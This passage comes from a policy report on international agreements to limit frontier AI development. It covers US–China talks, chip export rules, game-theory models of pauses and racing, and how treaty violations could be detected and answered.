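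The convention would do little to restrain a race for more capable models. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. Parties report to a conference of member states, which has no inspectors.

The UN's two AI bodies have broader membership and impose fewer duties. The General Assembly created both in 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess existing research and publish reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and other groups share experience. Its first session was due in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and a second is planned for New York in May 2027. Neither can order a state to do anything, and the General Assembly limited both to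 non-military AI. They could still help negotiators by giving them a shared account of the risks.

A series of global AI summits has also produced voluntary declarations. Governments at the first summit, in Britain in November 2023, agreed in the Bletchley Declaration to work together to identify risks. About 60 countries signed the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A year later, 92 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from the summit in India. Support has grown as the subject of the declarations has moved from safety towards sharing the benefits of AI. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

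Pax Silica is a different kind of club, which the United States launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Its members cooperate to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things the AI industry needs. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, an accord on AI supply chains. Pax Silica does not cap training or open members' data centres to inspection, but it brings together countries that control important parts of chip production, and they could use the same contacts to track chips if they ever agreed on a limit.

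The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering that are not legally binding, but countries that fall short of them can face serious consequences. Governments put the standards into national law. Officials from other countries then visit, read the laws, interview regulators and judge how well the system works in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public list, and banks elsewhere may treat customers from those countries as riskier. Governments could review each other's supervision of AI companies in the same way. The reviewers would be good at finding a weak regulator but would probably miss a data centre that the regulator had agreed to hide.

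The table compares these cases with two arms control treaties that nearly all states have joined.

| Agreement and number of states | Source of incentive | Formality | Compliance mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI incident channel: 2 | Early warning; less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Announced by both governments; no detailed terms published | None announced |
| Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration: 10 | Secure supplies of chips and materials | Political declaration | Cooperation among members; no inspectors |
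| Council of Europe AI convention: signatories include the EU, UK and US | Common standards; reputation | Treaty that needs ratification | Reports to a conference of the parties; national oversight |
| India AI summit declaration: 92 countries and organisations | Influence; a share in AI's benefits | Political declaration | None |
| UN AI panel and dialogue: open to all 193 members | Shared knowledge; a voice for smaller states | General Assembly resolution | None |
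| FATF: about 40 members; some 200 jurisdictions apply its standards | Access to foreign banks and investors | Non-binding standards put into national law | Peer review; public lists |
| NPT with IAEA safeguards: about 190 | Assurance about neighbours; access to civilian nuclear technology | Treaty, with separate inspection agreements | Declarations and inspections; referral to the UN Security Council |
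| Chemical Weapons Convention: 193 | Mutual disarmament; trade limits on outsiders | Treaty with detailed annexes | Declarations; routine inspections; inspections on request |

Legally binding agreements are not always the most closely checked. The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty but has no inspectors, while FATF examines its members closely under standards that are not legally binding. But FATF's reviewers do not ask to enter military sites. The two arms control treaties give inspectors a legally binding right of access, and a limit on frontier AI would also raise the question of whether inspectors may enter sensitive sites.

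### The United States and China since September 2026

Both governments published accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on 23–25 September. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits. They were to hold the next exchange by November and create a communication channel for incidents.

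The Chinese version has the same two elements. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also gives November as the date of the next round. The Chinese foreign ministry's official list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), covers much besides AI. According to KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026), the consensus dealt with tariff cuts, Iran and the loan of two giant pandas. The two countries' armed forces separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

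The US and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". Negotiators will have to settle what the term covers. Many researchers use it only for systems far beyond human ability, but the incidents that prompted the talks involved much weaker systems.

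Neither government has said which incidents would require a call or what the caller would have to disclose. Experts interviewed by VOA expect different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent entering computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. A government would be unlikely to report an attack it was responsible for.

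Triolo points out that each government first needs to learn of incidents itself, which means requiring its companies to report them. Technical staff would then have to judge whether a report was serious enough to pass on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several agencies in each country share responsibility for frontier AI and that neither country has a settled structure for coordinating them. Congress could require US companies to report incidents, and Wiblin sees signs of broad support there for doing so, although the reports would go to Congress rather than to Beijing.

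Besides preparing for emergencies, Washington could use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures, as IFP recommends. Before the September summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips over Chinese objections. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The Chinese ministry's account describes Trump as supporting cooperation with China but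 mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

At the UN Security Council, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express. The administration's own response to the risks was a voluntary accord with AI companies.

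China is much more supportive of global rules. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman says the UN should have a central role. But China has not accepted a slowdown either. It has publicly asked for coordination, common standards and human control, all of which are compatible with building more capable models as fast as possible.

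The most specific promise from Shenzhen is known mainly through Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, which would be a much narrower rule. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead over China, and that this competition did not affect the agreement. Global Times reported Xi's general call for human control but did not mention a military promise.

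The SI dialogue was due to meet by November, but accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in AsiaOne, Global Times and EconoTimes mention no session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will have tariff cuts to finalise there, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AI may therefore get little of their time.

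The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly made the case for a much stronger agreement in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

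Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that the second claim is harder to establish, because checks that reassure one state may endanger the other. Martin and Kelly's model would also need legal arrangements beyond those in the September understandings. National laws would have to require companies to report and admit auditors, and the two governments would have to agree on what each could learn from the results.

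Some of the technical tools for verifying a treaty do not exist yet, and Ansari finds that the most needed tools are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If that work began in 2027, parties could not rely on the meters before about 2032. Until then, a treaty would have to depend on records, inspectors and the chips already in use.

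## Giving states a reason to join and comply

No court can force the United States or China to join an AI agreement or comply with one. Each will join and comply only as long as it expects to be better off in the agreement than outside it. Earlier agreements have relied on several kinds of incentive, from fear of disaster to threats of attack, and each kind has failed at times.

### Fear of a shared catastrophe

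A government that thinks an AI race could end in disaster for everyone has a reason to stop racing, even if it distrusts its rival. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both feared nuclear war, and they agreed on a hotline within a year. But both also feared falling behind, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew from about 3,000 warheads to about 40,000 by 1986.

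Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, combine these two fears in one calculation. The guarantees are proposed tamper-resistant devices on AI chips that could prove how a chip was used or make it refuse forbidden work. In the model, two powers each get a value of 1 from keeping an agreement. If one breaks it and the other finds out, both race. The winner gets U and the loser gets nothing. There is also a probability d that the race ends in catastrophe, which leaves both with nothing. If the state that cheats first has a probability p of winning, cheating is worth

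U × (1 − d) × p

and it pays only if the result is above 1. With Aarne and Petrie's example values, U = 1.5 and d = 10%, a cheater needs a better than 74% chance of winning. Verification helps because a state whose violation is soon discovered gets only a small head start, which keeps its chance of winning closer to 50%.

The decision to join works the same way, except that one state may already be ahead. The table gives the expected value of racing when U is 1.5. Where that value is below 1, the state does better with the agreement.

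| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | State with a 50% chance of winning | State with an 80% chance | State with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| 35% | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Aarne and Petrie write that, given plausible values, joining may still suit a leader with an 80% chance of winning. With their own example values it does not, since racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and the agreement is worth 1. The leader would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08. The rival would have reason to offer them, because a race is worth only 0.27 to a state with a 20% chance of winning. If value could pass between them without loss, the rival could give up 0.1 and still be far better off than in a race. However, the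 concessions needed rise quickly with the value of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the leader needs concessions worth more than 0.44.

A concession to the leading country might be a larger share of the permitted chips or a guaranteed supply of minerals. That country would want much of it in advance, because if a rival later cancelled a mineral contract, the country might not be able to regain the lead it lost during a pause.

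States would also want protection against other members using the agreement to harm them. If chips enforce the rules, members could vote for rules that slow down the type of chip one country uses, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason. But a state with a veto could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update, because the chips would lock when their current rules expired, which would keep owners from staying on old rules. The parties could reduce this danger by letting chips fall back on basic rules that allow most ordinary uses, though Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

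### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, and much of the result depends on this. Under this assumption, equal rivals do better under the agreement than by racing even when the chance of catastrophe is zero, so they stay in it more from fear of each other than from fear of AI. If the loser instead kept half of what it had under the agreement, then with a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating would pay once a state's chance of winning reached 61%, rather than 74%. With no chance of catastrophe, equal rivals would gain nothing from an agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

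They also concede that a state far ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety, an option the model leaves out. A leading state that believed it could do this would see less danger in racing than they assume in the table. However, one of the paper's printed conditions makes cooperation look harder than it is. According to that condition, no chance of winning justifies cheating when d is above 1/U, but the paper's own inequality gives a limit of 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, the printed limit is 67% and the correct one is 33%.

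The d that matters is leaders' own estimate. Aarne and Petrie base their 10% on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They chose a higher figure because a race without coordination should be more dangerous, and because states that saw little danger would be unlikely to negotiate. But one of the two states may still see little danger. A president who thinks the risk is zero and the chance of winning is 80% values the race at 1.20, so the rival would have to offer more than twice as much as it would to a president who accepts the 10% estimate.

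### When a moratorium suits both sides

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a purely selfish state would want to pause the development of superintelligence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. Racing makes a state faster, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Pausing removes this risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W = 1 means the winner takes everything. If a state loses control, both states suffer a harm of C.

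By the paper's formulas, a state that expects its rival to pause does best to pause as well if

C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × (1 − p) − 1

where r is the 15% risk, p is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. Take two equal states, a winner who takes everything and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

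An agreement is most useful in this middle range, because each state needs only good evidence that the other is pausing. The model doesn't cover where that evidence would come from, but two changes in it would make a pause easier. If the loser of a race kept 30% of the benefits, the lower limit would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling σ would have a similar effect, because neither side could then be confident that a sprint would succeed.

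When one state has an 80% chance of winning, it will join a mutual pause if losing control is bad at all, but the other state will join only if losing control is at least 3.1 times as bad as winning is good. So the laggard holds out in Roussel and colleagues' model, while the leader holds out in Aarne and Petrie's. The agreements differ, since Roussel and colleagues let the leader keep its 80% chance of winning eventually, while Aarne and Petrie assume a deal that is equally good for both states. Negotiators can expect the same problem, because China has a reason to refuse a deal that preserves the American lead, and the United States has a reason to refuse parity.

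This model is even more sensitive to doubt about the danger. If leaders put the risk of losing control at 1% instead of 15% but still expect the same speed gain from racing, the lower limit for two equal states rises from 1.6 to about 38. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers and warn that such estimates are very uncertain.

The paper argues that governments are becoming more worried, citing opinion polls, the 2023 American executive order (since revoked) and the new AI safety institutes. But a poll finding that 61% of Americans think AI threatens humanity does not show what they would give up to avoid the threat. The paper concedes that treating a country as a single player leaves out its domestic politics. A president facing an election may care more about this year's economy than about a disaster that might happen under a successor.

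### Reciprocity

Under reciprocity, each state keeps a promise because the other does, and stops when the other stops. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. The two governments could move this quickly because they signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. But the lack of a treaty and inspections also meant that American officials were still arguing years later about whether Russia had done everything it promised.

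Reciprocity also requires that states still be able to respond after a breach. A country can answer a rival's tariff with its own, but it would have no effective response if one secret training run gave the rival a decisive lead. The threat to respond in kind therefore works only within the response window, the time other states have to act on a breakout before it becomes decisive. It also works badly when the two sides cannot agree on what counts as a breach, as has already happened between the United States and China over chips.

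### Shared benefits and the Montreal Protocol

An agreement can also offer its members something that outsiders don't get. The NPT promises cooperation on civilian nuclear energy, for example. But such a reward can help a state do what the agreement is supposed to prevent. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. AI chips would be an equally awkward reward, because inspectors would have to monitor every additional chip delivered to a member.

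The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer by phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, combined rewards with trade measures. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the agreement from 1990, and exporting CFCs to them from 1993. They later stopped buying outsiders' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank. Outsiders were exempt if they could show they were meeting the same limits.

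Poorer countries objected that rich ones had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals, such as converting a refrigerator factory. The fund's budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member state of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol.

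An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade measures and fund, but it would lack much of what made them work. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs and could expect to profit from selling them. The fund could pay to convert factories, but a state that stops training frontier models gives up an advantage over its rivals that may be impossible to replace or to compensate with money. CFCs had no comparable military value. The protocol also required little sacrifice from the United States, its leading supporter, which by US Environmental Protection Agency estimates would have gained from its own cuts even if no other country had made any.

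Cheating was also easier to discover than it would be with AI, because CFCs mix into the air, whereas a secret training run releases nothing that air samples could detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and air samples taken in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

### The chip rule of November 2026

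The United States already restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, which China badly wants. Export controls had long limited sales to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

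The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts this limit at the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among linked data centres. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre later starts renting them to such companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because American officials think that smugglers use those countries.

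ChinaTalk, which supports the rule, estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third of its frontier compute, meaning compute it can use to train the most advanced models. For every ten percentage points of that rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute would be a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and they depend on how strictly officials enforce the rule. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend content, such as videos, and Chinese companies can still rent through intermediaries that hide the customer's identity.

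Both governments seem to regard chips as valuable enough to bargain over, but the US export rule as written gives China no reason to accept a safety agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will judge applications case by case and has stated no criteria, so a Chinese company cannot earn access by accepting a cap on training or admitting auditors. In an interview reported by CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only once they are no longer the most advanced, a condition that doesn't depend on China's behavior.

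The rule may even make the stronger side harder to bring in. If it raised the American chance of winning from 80% to 90% in Aarne and Petrie's example, China would have more reason to want an agreement. But racing would be worth about 1.22 to the United States, up from 1.08, and China would have to offer almost three times as much to persuade it.

China's first response was angry. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who said the rule ran counter to what the two sides had agreed. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). American officials describe the rule as closing a gap in existing controls, so the two governments disagree about whether anyone has broken a promise.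 The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted that the dispute could also affect the planned first session of the two governments' AI safety dialogue.

China also has leverage. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States in retaliation for US chip controls, then suspended the ban in 2025 under a trade truce. China could have retaliated again by letting the suspension expire on 27 November 2026, but on 24 November it extended the suspension. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes a Chinese scholar, Zhao Minghao, who says Beijing is keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

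The rule provoked a threat, but in the rule's first two weeks China did not use the retaliatory measures it had ready. If the rule also speeds up China's chipmaking, Washington will have less to offer or withhold, and inspectors will have to track chips from factories that no American ally controls.

### Sanctions

Sanctions make breaking an agreement or staying outside it less attractive. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a penalty worth 0.1 would be enough for the 80% leader to prefer the agreement. But a government that expects to win a decisive advantage may expect to ignore sanctions afterwards, so the sanctions would have to hurt it before the race ended.

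Sanctions can push a state to accept limits, but they give it no reason to comply if it expects them whatever it does. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half after the United States and the EU tightened sanctions in 2012, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits.

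Neither the United States nor China would be an easy target for economic pressure, since each can hurt the other's economy. Smaller countries that host data centres are more exposed. BIS plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the chip rule, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions among the penalties it may consider. A treaty could use similar pressure against a country that sheltered secret training runs. But the chip rule may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules.

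### Threats of sabotage and force

Rivals could also threaten to stop a dangerous AI project themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would not try to gain control through superintelligence because it would expect sabotage, escalating from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to missile strikes on its data centres. In the two-player example, a threat that cut the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 60% would lower the value of racing to 0.81, without any concession from the other side.

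The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a training run that is about to produce superintelligence may look much like an ordinary one, so a state could attack too late or attack a harmless project. The target might treat a strike on its territory as the start of a war. Destroying a data centre also does not destroy a model if someone has copied the weights elsewhere.

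Past attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them without reliably ending them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into the secret programme that inspectors later missed. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, which left inspectors knowing less.

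An AI agreement would face a similar conflict between threats and inspections. A government that expects attacks on its data centres has good reason to hide where they are, but most verification plans begin by asking it to declare them.

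## Deciding what follows a violation, and how fast it must be found

A government tempted to break an agreement will weigh what it could gain against what the other parties would do if they found out. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter such a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gain. Let G be what a state gains by cheating if nobody responds, L what a timely response takes away from it, and p the chance that the others discover the violation in time to respond. Cheating does not pay if

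G < p × L

A discovery that comes after the cheater's lead has become decisive adds nothing to p.

The size of L matters as much as the quality of the inspectors. Suppose the other parties respond only by doing what they would have done without the agreement, such as resuming their own training runs. If this takes back exactly what the cheater gained, L equals G, and the condition fails even when detection is certain. In a 1961 article that Roberts (2001) examines in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé described the cheater's view of such a response as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To be deterred, the cheater has to expect to end up worse off than if it had complied. If L is three times G, a chance of detection slightly above one in three is enough.

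A response that leaves the cheater worse off usually harms the responder in some way too. Iklé thought states would have to accept higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race, and he doubted they would. The injured government might not want to endanger other policies that mattered more to it, and people around the world soon forget violations.

### How much time a cheater leaves

Gan estimates how many months "in time" might mean. In his model, two countries have paused frontier development, and one of them, the follower, is six months behind the leader. The follower then secretly resumes. It has two sources of progress. One is its own research, which adds capability at a speed a. The other is diffusion, learning from what the leader has already done, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is g at the start and a stays constant, the follower catches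 the halted leader after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δg/a) months

Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so closing the last part of the gap depends on the follower's own research. In Gan's main example, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months.

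The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. It shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because companies keep installing chips to serve customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. In his model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so that speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. An inspectorate that finds violations within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

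Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. He assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond. A successful cheater gains 0.7 over compliance, and a timely response reduces its payoff by 2.2. By the inequality above, the chance of timely detection must be at least 32%. Reaching that chance is more expensive when the window is shorter, because inspectors must find the violation sooner. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing and racing.

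| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Catch-up time in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months long, at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter a violation, but the two countries would rather race than pay for it.

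The 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government might find this intolerable if a single success could be decisive. To keep the chance of success below 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what they are willing to pay in the example.

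### The assumptions behind the dates

Gan acknowledges that he made up the values of pausing, racing and winning, and the cost of monitoring. The lag and the catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. The dates therefore illustrate how an agreement could run out of time, and are not forecasts. When Gan varies one assumption at a time, compute growth and the cost of monitoring change the date most, though a few other changes can prevent an agreement altogether.

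| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |
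| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, but deterrence does not fail there. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, so by month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. To reflect this, Gan lowers the assumed chance of a catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the agreement more valuable and a breakout less tempting.

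The Plan A pause described earlier would last five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring than the example assumes, or a way to slow the growth of compute. If the two countries also stopped adding chips, the window in the model would not shrink. Companies that want the chips to serve customers would resist this freeze.

The deterrent is a threat to resume racing, and it works only if the leader would carry it out. In the main example, governments believe that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan's simulation of the same scenario gives 80%. A leader who believed the 80% figure would rather stay paused and lose its position than restart, so a cheater would have nothing to fear. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race survivable enough, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is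 28%, the agreement is worth so little that it lasts a few days at the baseline cost of monitoring. The example works between these extremes, and nobody knows where real governments' beliefs would fall.

Catching up might also not be decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The game therefore fits a world where even a temporary lead is dangerous. Gan leaves out false findings and the secrets that monitoring might expose, which would both make an agreement harder.

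### From suspicion to response

In this model, each month the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months, and a month spent arguing about the evidence after a finding would have the same effect. Negotiators therefore have to set the procedure and its deadlines in advance.

The first step is a request for clarification. If records account for only 15 million of the 20 million chip-hours that a data centre must explain, as in the earlier example, the operator may have a good explanation for the other 5 million. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to reply to such a request.

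A state that is not satisfied with the answer can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place it chooses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request one anywhere on another party's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, although the treaty's executive council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Under an arrangement called managed access, the inspected state can cover equipment and documents that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must then make a reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way.

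No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a visit that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and invites a request in return. The IAEA has a comparable power, but an early attempt to use it failed. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT.

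A data centre poses an extra difficulty because its operator can erase logs and move weights elsewhere in minutes. Even 12 hours' notice might be too long unless the operator had already handed over fingerprints of its records that would expose later changes.

The next step is a finding, which should state what happened and how serious it is. War on the Rocks outlines an agreement in which a jointly governed secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and requests managed access when it finds a discrepancy. The parties would define in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. During the Cold War, according to Roberts, American officials learned to distinguish Soviet cheating that was militarily significant from cheating that mainly cast doubt on Soviet honesty. An AI agreement could likewise distinguish a late declaration from an undeclared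 cluster, and both from a training run far above the cap.

If the only available response is to end the agreement, the parties will probably overlook small violations, and a patient cheater can build up an advantage from them. A graduated response avoids this by starting with penalties that a government would actually impose. For AI, the steps might be:

- more frequent inspections at the violator's expense;
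- a temporary cut in its permitted computing capacity;
- trade restrictions, including on chips;
- suspension of the limits on the other parties.

A serious breach should lead straight to the last step, since a cheater could use the time spent on the earlier ones. The disputed machines could also stay switched off while inspectors investigate, so that delay doesn't help the cheater. An honest operator wrongly suspected of cheating would then lose money, and the agreement might have to provide for compensation.

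Suppose an agreement allows 10 days for clarification, 5 to admit inspectors, 14 to analyse what they find and 14 for consultation. In Gan's example, this 43-day delay would make cooperation end at about month 13 instead of month 18.9, even if the leader could restart instantly.

Parties can also decide in advance what happens if they fail to agree. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a party could complain to the UN Security Council, and earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto, which can normally block sanctions, could therefore bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

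Suspension lets a state stop complying without giving up the agreement for good. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, allows a party to a two-state treaty to suspend it if the other commits a material breach. But a state can also use an alleged breach as an excuse to suspend. In 2023, Russia accused the United States of not complying with New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between them, and suspended its participation. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

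### Who judges

In a joint commission, the parties judge each other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972, partly to handle questions about compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. The members could discuss secret evidence without showing it to anyone else, but neither side could outvote the other. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. Both sides could tolerate a six-year argument over a radar that was never finished, but a process that slow would be useless if states had only seven months to respond to a violation.

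An international agency can send its own inspectors and publish what they find. These findings matter most to other countries, whose help the injured state may need to impose sanctions or to close rented data centres abroad. Governments have often doubted evidence from the United States alone. Roberts cites the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, which convinced few of America's friends. He also suspects that some governments found it easier to question American evidence than to act on it.

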